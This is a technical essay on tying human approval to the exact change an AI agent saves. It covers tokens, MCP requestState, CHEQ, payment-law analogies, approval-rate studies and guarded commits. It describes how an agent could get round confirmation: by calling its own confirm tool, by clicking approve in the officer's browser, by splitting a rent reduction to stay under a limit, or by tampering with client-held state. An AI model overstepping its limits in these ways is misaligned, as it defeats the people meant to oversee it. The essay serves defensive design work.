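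The toolkit can tie a token to an individual user only if the login system supplies an identifier for that person. Otherwise, it uses the identity of the client software, which many users may share. If a separate proxy handles logins, the toolkit doesn't check the user unless the developer supplies an identity. Without that identity, u-311 could use u-208's token even though the developer had left the protection switched on.

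If a reduction needs a manager's consent, the token should name the manager as approver. Schrock bars whoever initiated an action from approving it and lets a policy require several different approvers.

Sometimes the server saves the new rent, but the connection fails before the officer's browser receives the reply. The browser cannot detect whether the save took place, so it sends the request again. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to handle such retries. The client attaches a unique key to the request, and if the request is repeated, the server returns the original result. The draft lists Stripe and Adyen among the companies that already use a header with this name.

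The `request_key` in the pseudocode likewise lets the server distinguish a browser repeating one click from somebody using the token again in another tab. If the office does not need that distinction, the server can return the earlier result in both cases, provided it saves nothing new.

The server looks for an earlier result before it checks the version or the expiry. If it checked the version first, it would find version 13 and tell the officer that somebody had changed the record, when the officer's own approval had done so. If it checked the expiry first, it would respond to a retry after ten minutes by reporting an expired proposal, even though the new rent was already in force. The server therefore has to keep the result for longer than the token is valid.

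Jena and Dalal also recommend a 422 response if a client reuses a key with a different payload, and a 409 if the retry arrives while the server is still processing the original request. The pseudocode instead makes that retry wait for the lock, after which the server can return the finished result.

### Where to keep the proposal

A server has to carry the payload from drafting to saving. It can store the payload itself, give it to the client in a protected token, or have a separate confirmation server show it to the user and sign the decision.

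| | Stored row | Self-contained token | Signed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The payload stays on the server, so a client cannot alter it | The server detects any alteration by the client | Other systems can check what the confirmation server approved |
| State it needs | One row for each pending draft | A secret key; also a list of used tokens if each must work only once | The pending transaction, signing keys and user accounts on the confirmation server |
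| Who can read the payload | People with access to the server's database, and anyone who receives the draft for review | The client too, unless the server encrypts it | The service that owns the data, the confirmation server and the approver |

#### A stored row

The pseudocode, like Pimcore, uses a stored row. If the random identifier leaks into a log, it reveals nothing about the tenant. The server can withdraw a draft by deleting the row, and can enforce single use just by changing the row's state.

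Every copy of the server must be able to find the row. ai-tool-guard keeps its pending tokens in the memory of one running program, so a restart loses them and a second copy cannot access them. A shared database avoids both problems. But the housing office then stores health information in drafts that may never be approved, so it needs a rule for deleting them.

Storing the payload safely does not help much if the software then sends it elsewhere for approval. In one of ai-tool-guard's examples, a program posts the tool's name and all its arguments to a Slack channel for approvers. If the housing office used that code, everyone in the channel could read about the tenant's cancer.

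#### A token that the client carries

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol changed how servers ask users questions. In earlier versions, a server could send the client a question while the original tool call stayed open. This was awkward for large services that spread requests across many machines, because the answer had to reach the machine that was waiting for it.

Under the new rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends the first request by returning a question and, optionally, a piece of text called requestState. The client gets the user's answer and repeats the original call with that answer and an exact copy of requestState. Any machine with the right key can then check the text and complete the call without having stored anything about the first request.

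This text is vulnerable because the client holds it while the user decides. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) describes a server that records that it is at step 1 of deleting three files. A dishonest client changes the step to 2 and substitutes a different file. The server then resumes past the consent request and deletes the wrong file. In the housing office, the same trick could turn a pending rent reduction into an approved one for another tenant.

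Base64 encoding, which turns data into plain characters, gives the text no protection because anyone can decode and change it. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to treat requestState as if an attacker controlled it. If the text can affect permissions, access to data or what the program does, the server must protect it against alteration, check it and reject it if the check fails. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the important parts of the original request in the protected text.

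These measures do not guarantee that a token is used only once. A client could present a valid token twice before it expires, so the specification requires servers to enforce single use where it matters. Körbächer recommends a one-time value for destructive operations, so the server has to store the values already used. It can delete each value once the token expires, but to answer late retries it must keep the result for longer. The main advantage of a self-contained token, that the server stores nothing, therefore largely disappears for payments and deletions, where people most want confirmation.

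The Python toolkit's standard server encrypts and checks requestState by default, using a new key each time the program starts. If an officer answers after a restart, or the answer reaches another copy of the server, the officer has to start again unless the developer has set up a shared key. Developers who use the toolkit's low-level server have to turn on the protection themselves.

The toolkit's built-in checks compare the arguments of the two calls but not the version of the target record. The arguments may be identical even if a colleague has edited record 4417 between the calls. To detect such an edit, the housing office's developer would have to add version 12 to requestState and compare it with the record's current version before saving.

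Encrypting requestState prevents the client from reading data the server adds, such as the tenant's current rent or an internal risk score. It does not hide the rent and note that the assistant's application sends as arguments in both the original call and the second one. Körbächer advises developers to leave out anything the server can recompute from the arguments, partly because clients may copy requestState into their own logs. A digest of the note is enough to detect a change, so requestState doesn't need to include the full text.

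#### An object signed by a confirmation server

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes moving the confirmation out of the assistant's application. The assistant calls the service that owns the data, and the service replies that it has accepted the request but still needs a person's confirmation. The reply contains separate web addresses for the confirmation page, the pending transaction and the result, which the assistant can collect later.

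The user's application opens the confirmation page in a browser, where the user logs in. The confirmation server then fetches the proposed action directly from the service that owns the data. That service has signed the action with a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that others can check with the matching public key. The confirmation server displays the action and, if the user accepts, adds its own signature and sends the signed action back. The assistant does not supply the page's content, so it cannot describe a business-class ticket there as economy.

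The signed object, also called a CHEQ, lists the operation and its exact values, such as a flight number, a date and a price of $1,200. It includes the descriptions shown to the user because they may influence the decision. An auditor could later check the object without trusting the assistant's log.

Rosenberg and colleagues left important parts of CHEQ unfinished. They require protection against replaying old confirmations, but their example object has no user, expiry, record version or one-time value. They also mark the format of the second signature "TBD". They submitted the proposal as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the body that develops internet standards. The last revision, from October 2025, has expired, so CHEQ is better treated as a design than as something a developer can adopt.

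Another organisation could run the confirmation server, which would give users one place to see everything they have approved. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could be controversial. The housing office would have to send the tenant's diagnosis to that organisation, which could also build a record of officers' decisions across many services. If the office ran the server itself, it would avoid that disclosure, but the evidence would be less independent.

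CHEQ can also keep sensitive values from the model. In one CHEQ example, a user asks an assistant to transfer money, and the assistant calls a "transfer funds" tool that takes no account numbers or amounts. The bank replies with the address of its own page, where the user enters the details, and the assistant receives only confirmation that the transfer went through. Here the bank also acts as the confirmation server, and no signed CHEQ object is needed.

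The housing office could do the same with the note. The assistant would propose the new rent, and the officer would type the reason on the office's own page. The model would not receive the diagnosis unless the officer had already mentioned it in the conversation. The officer would have to write the note without the assistant's help, but a short reason probably takes no longer to write than to check.

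Schrock's draft, published by a single company in August 2026, fills in many of the details that CHEQ leaves open. It uses RFC 8785 canonical form and a SHA-256 digest, and requires a one-time value of at least 128 random bits. In the recommended version, the approver signs with a key on their own device, so the company running the approval service cannot forge the signature. The draft describes the resulting receipt as "evidence, not authorization". The service receiving it must still check its current policy and make sure that nobody has already used the approval. Checking a receipt offline cannot show whether an unconnected service has already accepted it.

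### What a token cannot prove

A valid token shows that the change being saved is the one the server proposed, but not that a person agreed to it. Suppose the developer gives the model both functions from the pseudocode as tools and runs them under the officer's login. The model calls `propose`, receives the token, computes the digest and calls `confirm`. The user, version and expiry are all correct and the token is unused, so the server saves the rent reduction even though u-208 never saw it.

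Software that passes on approvals can produce the same result. According to ai-tool-guard's *Approval* documentation, either a person or an automated system can answer an approval request. The library's simplest example approves every request under an administrator's name without asking anyone. The sample client in the Python toolkit's guide answers the server's question with "accept" and a fixed value. Both are reasonable as short demonstrations, but a server that received such an answer could not distinguish it from a person's decision.

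The confirmation therefore has to reach the server through the person's own authenticated session. The housing office's server should accept `propose` from the assistant's account but refuse `confirm` from it. The officer would log in to the housing system directly, and their browser would then send the confirmation. A developer can test this by giving the assistant a valid token, telling it to confirm the change, and checking that the server refuses.

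This is harder with the Model Context Protocol, because the assistant's application normally displays the question and returns the answer. The protocol also lets a server send the user to a web page to answer. If the housing office owns that page and requires the officer to log in, it no longer has to rely on the assistant's application to report the decision truthfully.

Moving the confirmation to another channel works only if the assistant has no access to that channel. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a version of CHEQ for voice assistants in which a gateway reads the proposal aloud, listens for the answer and sends it to the confirmation server. They allow the gateway to be part of the same system as the assistant. The user then has no separate page to check, and a speech recognition error could register a spoken "no" as an approval.

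*SUDP* (2026) is a protocol for agents that need to use passwords or other secrets. It keeps the secret in a separate program, much as Bindschaedler and colleagues do with the credential for saving a change. The user signs permission for one operation, and the program checks the signature before carrying out the operation.

A separate session may still not be enough if the assistant can control the officer's browser, because it could open the confirmation page while the officer is logged in and click "approve". CHEQ relies on the login alone and does not try to establish that the user is human. Schrock's recommended method requires a fingerprint or PIN on the approver's device for each approval, and the device signs a digest that covers the exact action. An agent controlling the browser could open the request but could not supply the fingerprint.

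Even then, the signature proves only that somebody used a key registered to u-208. Whoever controls the register could add their own key under the officer's name and sign with it. Schrock therefore requires the organisation itself to sign the register of approvers' keys. If the organisation lets the approval service run the register, an administrator or a group of existing approvers has to sign each new entry.

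## What the person is shown and how carefully they read it

A token can tie u-208's approval to the right payload even if the officer never saw the note, because the page that displays the draft can compute a correct digest of the whole payload while showing only the two rent figures.

### Building the screen from the payload

The assistant might describe its draft to the officer like this:

> I've drafted a rent reduction for record 4417, from 612.00 to 540.00 a month. Shall I save it?

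This is accurate, but it leaves out the note, and nothing in it would make the officer suspect that there is one. If the server builds the screen from the payload, the officer sees every value that would change:

| Field | Version 12 | After saving |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | 612.00 | 540.00 |
| Note | (empty) | reduced after cancer diagnosis, daughter phoned |

The officer can now remove the diagnosis before approving. A model writes its summary separately from its tool call, so the two may differ. The summary might omit a field, or give the rent as 540.00 when the tool call contains 450.00. *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion piece by Gervais, the head of a technology company, recommends taking the critical details on an approval screen from the same structured description that the software will carry out. The agent can still explain why it recommends the action.

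The explanation may sway the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, because the prose might persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic added the prose and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. The test involved a model rather than a person, and because Anthropic added both at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prose. Still, an officer who first reads "routine correction" could easily look less closely at the figures below it.

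A housing office that wants to keep the assistant's explanation could put it below the comparison and label it as the assistant's. It could also leave recommendations out of the prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of permission prompts for everyday tasks, left them out of its prompts.

A screen built from the payload can still be incomplete. A template for rent changes might have a place for the old rent and the new rent but none for a note. It is safer for the program to go through the payload and display whatever it finds:

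```
show_proposal(p):
    r = load(p.target, p.version)
    show r.tenant_name, r.address
    for each field in p.changes:
        show label(field), or the field's raw name
        show r[field] and p.changes[field] in full
    if the page cannot show a field:
        disable "approve"
```

The tenant's name and address are not in the payload, so the server has to look them up. An officer who doesn't see them might not notice that record 4417 belongs to the wrong tenant. The old values come from version 12, so the version check covers them too.

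The page should show long notes in full. If the note began with two sentences about payment dates, a preview of the first 40 characters would hide the diagnosis. The page should also treat the note as plain text, because web formatting could hide some of the words. The digest can't detect any of these faults, so developers have to test the page with unusual proposals and compare the screen with the payload.

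#### When the payload is not enough

A record edit is fairly easy to display because the payload contains the values that the software will write, but a command may show much less about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `python3 setup.py`. The prompt contains the exact command, but the user can't judge what it will do without opening the file and reading the code. For actions like this, the software would have to show the resulting changes, for instance by running the command on a copy first.

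Even a complete list of changes may leave out what the person needs to know. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information for judging an agent's action may lie outside that action. If officers could approve reductions only up to 50.00 a month, the assistant could split the 72.00 reduction into reductions of 50.00 and 22.00. Each would look acceptable on its own, so the screen for the second would have to mention the first.

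In another opinion piece, *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky proposes that the screen show the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the affected records, the money or data at stake and the consequences. He also wants people to have a visible way to refuse, ask a question or send the decision to someone with different authority. The last option would help an officer who can check the figure but can't grant the reduction.

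With so much on the screen, however, the person could overlook the note. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. It suggests that vendors focus on important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used, and that prompts should indicate whether the user could recover from a mistake. For the rent reduction, the screen could show the changed values first, followed by a line such as "You can restore the old rent, but this will not correct bills already sent." Background details could go behind a link, but the changed values should stay on the screen.

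### How payment law handles the same problem

Banks in the EU already have to tie a customer's approval to what the customer agreed to pay. Remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud, as the recitals to the EU rules explain. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore requires "dynamic linking" between the payment and the code that authorises it. Its requirements translate readily to the rent reduction:

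| Article 5 | Equivalent for the rent reduction |
|---|---|
| The payer knows the amount and the payee | The officer sees the tenant, the new rent and the note |
| The authentication code is specific to both | The token is specific to the payload |
| The code that the bank accepts matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to | The server compares the payload with the one the officer saw |
| Any change to either one invalidates the code | A change to 450.00 needs a new decision |

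Suppose a customer approves a payment of €80 to a plumber, and malicious software then replaces the plumber's account with another. The code was specific to the plumber, so the bank must not accept it for the altered payment. Article 5 also requires the bank to protect the information displayed to the payer throughout the process. Otherwise, malicious software could display the plumber's name while the customer authorises a payment to somebody else, and the code would still be correct. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

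The rule covers only two values and leaves out the message a customer attaches to the payment, which is the closest equivalent of the housing officer's note. If a developer copied the rule literally, it would protect the record number and the rent, but the assistant could still rewrite the note after approval.

The minimum for batches is weaker still. If a customer approves several payments together, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the article does not mention the individual amounts. If a batch paid €100 to one supplier and €900 to another, somebody could swap the amounts without changing the total or the payees, and the wording on batches alone would not invalidate the code. A bank can also include each amount. The housing office should do so for a batch of rent changes, because an error that cancels out in the total would still give two tenants the wrong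 rent.

The regulation also lets banks skip strong authentication for some payments:

- **Small payments.** A remote payment may be exempt if it is no more than €30. In addition, either the total since the last strong authentication must not exceed €100, or the customer must have made no more than five such payments in a row.
- **Trusted payees.** The customer authenticates when adding a payee to a list, and the bank may then skip the step for payments to that payee.
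- **Recurring payments.** The customer authenticates the first in a series with the same amount and payee.

These exemptions resemble standing permissions, but they have clearer limits than "always allow". A run of small payments eventually triggers another check, and a recurring payment loses its exemption if the amount changes. The housing office could similarly let small corrections through without a prompt until their total for one tenant reaches a limit. That would also catch the reduction that the assistant split in two.

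### Presence, identity and consent

When software records that a person approved a change, it may have evidence only that somebody touched a device. Gervais distinguishes this from evidence of who the person was and what they agreed to.

He illustrates the difference with WebAuthn, a web standard for logging in with a security key, phone or computer. Its test of "user presence" is usually a touch. "User verification" goes further and may involve a PIN, password or fingerprint. Neither shows what the person thought they were approving. A face scan may not even show that the person meant to log in, because a front-facing camera can capture a face during ordinary use. NIST's current guidelines therefore require a deliberate action with a face scan, such as tapping a button.

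| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A touch on a security key | Somebody was at the device | Who it was and what they saw |
| A PIN or fingerprint check on the device | The registered user probably took part | What they saw |
| A signature over details that trusted software displayed | The user approved those details | Whether they read and understood them |

IBM, working with the identity company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico, describes an approval system for AI agents that combines several kinds of evidence. The system sends a decision-maker a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and for high-risk actions that person must also tap a physical key. IBM presents the tap as proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action, but a tap alone supports only the first row of the table. To support IBM's claim, the system would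 also have to verify who held the key and tie the key's signature to the request on the screen.

With Secure Payment Confirmation, a web technology from the standards body W3C, the browser displays the payment in its own dialog and the customer's device signs the payment details. With WebAuthn alone, a bank could put the amount into the challenge, a value that the device signs during login. But the browser doesn't display the challenge, so the signature would not show that the customer had seen the amount. W3C calls Secure Payment Confirmation a "user consent layer" above WebAuthn.

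The bank then compares the signed details with the payment it expects, because a dishonest merchant could give one amount to the browser and another to the bank. According to Gervais, the technology's specification is still a W3C Candidate Recommendation Draft, not yet a final standard.

When a person approves a payment, the browser displays the terms, and the party that wants approval cannot control that display. The confirmation server in CHEQ works the same way. Neither design proves that a person has read the terms, and Gervais accepts that even a well-designed process cannot prove understanding.

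### How often people approve, and what they miss

Most of the published figures on approval prompts come from Anthropic. In its account of how it built auto mode, the company reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August 2026, it reported 97 per cent. The two figures may cover different users or periods, so they don't establish a trend.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a careful reader would also approve safe, routine commands, and Anthropic notes that most prompts probably concern these. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of the individual permission requests. People may read plans more closely, but they may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas a request to run a routine test often has only one sensible answer.

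People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

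That interpretation is plausible, though people who keep using a coding agent for months may have been more confident from the start. It is also less reassuring for a housing office, because an assistant that edits live records may save a change before the officer can interrupt.

By August 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that used such approvals to learn which prompts to drop could stop asking about actions that users had approved only because they were tired or in the habit of approving.

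*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some reports fell in both groups. Some users faced hundreds of prompts per session. Reports like these can show how approval fails but not how often, because people rarely report sessions that go well.

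#### A test with planted commands

You can't tell from approval rates how many bad actions people miss, because nobody knows how many there were. To address this, Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

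The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic sells the product and used the result to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50, which could explain part of the decline within sessions. Even so, a catch rate this low is hard to dismiss, particularly because the commands were meant to be obvious.

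#### Evidence from medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the clearest experiment in the review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

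| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The review cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system. It also says that fluent text from a language model could plausibly make the bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

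Explanations may not help people much in catching wrong AI advice, which is another reason not to rely on an assistant's account of why its draft is right. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from wrong advice.

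However, not everyone accepts what an AI system drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to study 75 health professionals in New York who received AI-drafted replies to patients, and found that they used only 19.4 per cent of them. Changing the model's instructions raised usage from 12 to 20 per cent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low adoption in real-world pilots, and clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts they did use.

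The difference may be due to the task. A clinician who ignores a draft can write their own reply or decide that the message needs none, whereas a Claude Code user who rejects a command delays their own work. Low usage is also weak evidence of how well clinicians spot errors, because someone can ignore many good drafts and still send a bad one. The housing officer is closer to the Claude Code user, because the draft is ready, the officer asked for it, and "approve" is the quickest way to finish.

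### Whether confirmation is a formality

These findings support a serious objection to confirmation. If people approve nearly everything and miss most planted dangers, the prompt may add delay without preventing much harm. Once the log shows that u-208 approved the note, the office can also blame that officer for the mistake, even if the officer had 60 drafts to review that morning.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) makes a related criticism of commercial products. It examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and argues that asking by default can make users seem to be in control while the products reduce their actual control. Claude and Codex asked users by default but also appeared to use AI to review actions automatically. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions in that browser. Someone who receives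 a few prompts may wrongly assume that the agent always asks.

The objection is strongest against frequent prompts about matters the person can't easily judge, and weaker when the person knows something the software doesn't. The officer remembers agreeing on 540.00 with the tenant and could recognise 450.00 as wrong without any technical knowledge. The officer is probably less likely to notice the note, because a sentence about the tenant's illness would look familiar and true.

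#### Fewer prompts

The most common response is to ask for confirmation less often, so that people take each prompt more seriously. The planted-command test gives this some support, since testers caught more of the planted commands early in a session than later, but they still missed about 83 per cent early on. Showing fewer prompts may therefore keep attention from declining without raising it above its low starting level.

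Actions that no longer need a prompt must be checked some other way. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, out of 1,053.

The classifier did worse in an earlier evaluation, where it missed 17 per cent of a sample of only 52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's employees had asked for. In most of these misses, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier wrongly treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

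Fewer prompts also cost less. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that, for a bank's customer-service agent, human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the costs that varied with use. The column recommends reserving human judgment for high-risk cases.

An office that reduces its prompts should check the effects of the change as well as whether staff like it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three ways of granting permission, including reusable plain-language rules. It measures whether the agent completes the required actions, whether users block the unwanted ones, how many prompts they see and how much time they spend. The first two measures matter because an agent that does nothing would also produce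 no prompts.

#### Batches and required reasons

Batching related changes could make errors easier to see. Among 23 rent changes on one screen, a reduction of 72.00 would stand out if the others were all about 5.00. But a tired officer could also approve all 23 at once without reading any of them. The payment rules permit batches, but that doesn't show that people review them well. None of the experiments described above compared batches with single prompts.

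The system could also make the officer give a reason before approving. Having to write "agreed by phone on Monday" might prompt the officer to think about the call. But people can type "ok" every time, and a housing officer asked to justify the reduction may well write that the tenant has cancer. The confirmation would then create a second copy of information that the officer should have removed. A short list of reasons to choose from, such as "agreed with tenant" or "corrects an error", would avoid this. None of the experiments above tested required reasons either.

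*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings reduced how much people adopted an AI system's bias. An office could easily add a warning, but people may stop noticing it if it appears on every draft.

#### Planted errors and rejection rates

An office could also test its own reviewers by planting errors among the drafts. Tsipursky proposes a simulation in which an agent makes a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes a term. The organisation would measure whether employees notice the change and, as a separate test of the token, whether the software cancels the original approval.

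Anthropic's study used planted commands to measure attention, but it did not test whether people read more carefully when they know that some prompts are tests. Regular tests could make staff read more carefully, but they could also teach staff to look for the kind of error that the office usually plants.

Planted errors are especially useful because the rejection rate alone is so hard to interpret. If an officer never rejects a correct draft, then:

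rejection rate = share of drafts with errors × share of errors the officer catches

A rejection rate of 3 per cent could mean that 3 per cent of drafts are wrong and the officer catches them all. It could also mean that 22 per cent are wrong and the officer catches 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did, so that 19 of every 100 drafts are wrong and go through.

Suppose the housing office plants 50 errors and its officers catch 20, or 40 per cent. If they also reject 30 of 1,000 real drafts because of errors, the office can estimate that about 75 of the drafts were wrong (30 divided by 0.4) and that 45 of those got through. This estimate is rough because the office planted only 50 errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is about 28 to 54 per cent, which puts the number of wrong drafts between roughly 56 and 109. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors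 are as hard to spot as the real ones, so an unnecessary diagnosis in a note would be a fairer test than a rent of 5,400.00, which would be too easy to spot.

The test drafts should concern invented tenants, and the commit check should block them from being saved even if an officer approves them, so that the office doesn't risk causing the harm it is trying to measure.

The Business Times column argues that an organisation may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if its rejection rate is low, but should be able to explain what risk it controls. If the housing office keeps confirmation only to establish who authorised a change, it should not count the step as protection against wrong rents.

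### What the EU AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. The article calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output.

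The duty in Article 14 concerns awareness and does not set a level of attention. The article contains no minimum catch rate, no maximum number of prompts per hour and no requirement to plant errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* similarly criticizes current legislation for not defining specific criteria for adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

*From model failure to system harm* describes recent work which argues that a clinician's presence is not enough for oversight without the knowledge and mental space to judge the output, the authority to decide and an effective opportunity to intervene. In the housing office, u-208 would need to know what rent the tenant had agreed to, and have time to read the note, the authority to grant the reduction and a way to stop it.

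An assistant that drafts edits to tenant records may not be high-risk under the Act, particularly if it only fills in what an officer has already decided. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so an assistant that assessed who should receive a reduction could be classified differently. A tired officer would be equally likely to miss the note under either classification.

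## From the decision to the saved change

When u-208 clicks "approve", the rent on record 4417 is still 612.00. Several programs may have to run before the rent changes to 540.00, and any of them can lose the decision, ignore it or apply it to a different change.

### Why a log entry cannot authorise a change

Suppose the program that saves changes searches the audit log for a line such as "u-208 approved, record 4417" and saves the change if it finds one. In March, the line refers to the reduction to 540.00. In June, the assistant drafts a further reduction to 400.00, which nobody approves. The program finds the March line and saves the new rent anyway. The line is still accurate in June because it describes a past event. A commit check would compare the March decision with the June draft and stop the save.

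The guarded-commit design of Bindschaedler and colleagues provides such a test. The system stores each decision as a structured record in a ledger, a log that programs can add to but not edit. Just before the action, a component called the commit adapter reads the record and checks four conditions:

1. The workflow passed through an approval step of the required type.
2. The decision falls under the policy version and the earlier ledger entries that the system fixed when the transaction began.
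3. The content about to take effect is the content the person approved.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it was entitled to do so.

The approval step must be on the path the workflow took. If officers can approve reductions of up to 50.00 a month and larger ones need a manager, u-208's approval on the path for small reductions cannot authorise a reduction of 72.00. The program that runs the workflow supplies the list of completed steps, or a validator rebuilds it from signed records. The language model never supplies the list, because it could include a step that never took place.

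Fixing the policy version lets an auditor rerun the check later under the same rules. But if the office lowered the officers' limit while the draft was waiting, the contract as written would still apply the old limit, whereas an approval under Schrock's proposal would lapse.

The adapter matches content by comparing digests. If the officer edits the assistant's draft before accepting it, for example by changing 540.00 to 560.00, the record contains separate digests of the draft, the edit and the result. Before adding the record to the ledger, the system confirms that applying the edit to the draft produces exactly that result. The adapter then accepts only the edited version. An auditor who also has the stored texts can tell which values came from the assistant and which from the officer.

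The last condition allows a workflow to skip human confirmation if somebody has already decided an equivalent case. The policy must be the same, the two cases must match when written in a canonical form, and the earlier reviewer must still have the necessary authority. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision. Like a standing permission, this record can authorise a change but isn't a confirmation, so it should not list u-208 as having approved the new draft.

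#### Who holds the credential

These checks are useless if the assistant can save the rent without going through the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe several ways to keep the final credential away from the agent. The system can issue the adapter a short-lived credential for one action and one digest. A network rule can allow only a checking proxy to reach the database, or the operating system can hide the credential from the agent's tools.

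Coding agents often lack this separation of access. Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials, so an agent could use them to make changes directly. In the housing office, the assistant's database account should be able to read tenant records and add proposals, but only the adapter's account should be able to change a rent. A developer can test this by trying to change the rent in record 4417 from the assistant's account, which the database should refuse.

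The design still relies on the adapter, the ledger service and the programs that manage and validate transactions. Someone who controls any of these can defeat it. It also assumes one decision-maker at each approval step, so it would have to be extended to handle a reduction that both an officer and a manager must approve.

### What the tests of guarded commits show

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 workflow plans and introduced three kinds of fault: a missing approval step, a step of the wrong type, and a step that covered only some of the paths. Their validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on the faults its designers anticipated. It does not show whether an agent could get around the adapter, because the plans involved no attacker and no real credentials.

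They also converted 271,035 public traces into the records that their design would have produced. In the 252,386 traces that included the content of the decision, replaying it gave the same digest as before. So a system can store the approved content and retrieve it unchanged. The test did not cover what the reviewers saw on their screens. None of the traces contained proof of a reviewer's authority, so the researchers had to invent that information to test the corresponding check.

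The traces revealed more about reusing decisions. The researchers simulated a policy that skipped review if an identical case had come up before or an automatic rule applied, then compared the outcome with the person's actual decision.

| Type of decision | Traces | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews that disagreed with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | About 1% |
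| Machine translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | About 38% |

In the translation data, the ledger showed that much of the disagreement came from a single rule, which skipped reviews of short segments from subjects classed as low-risk. About 63 per cent of the reviews skipped under that rule alone disagreed with the translator. Rent reductions could fail in the same way. Two drafts might contain the same amount and reason when only one tenant had agreed to the figure, and an agreement made by telephone would not be in the data. Reuse is safe only if the comparison includes everything that matters to the decision.

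These results show that the records are feasible, but without a comparison with a live approval system, such as GitHub's protected branches, they do not show that organisations using the records would save fewer unauthorised changes.

### Whether decisions take effect

A commit check can stop a change that nobody approved, but it can't ensure that an approved change is made. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate duties. Rejected work must stop, and approved work must finish if it is still possible and its conditions still hold. Testing only one of these duties shows little, because a system can meet the first by never acting and the second by always acting.

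#### Language models

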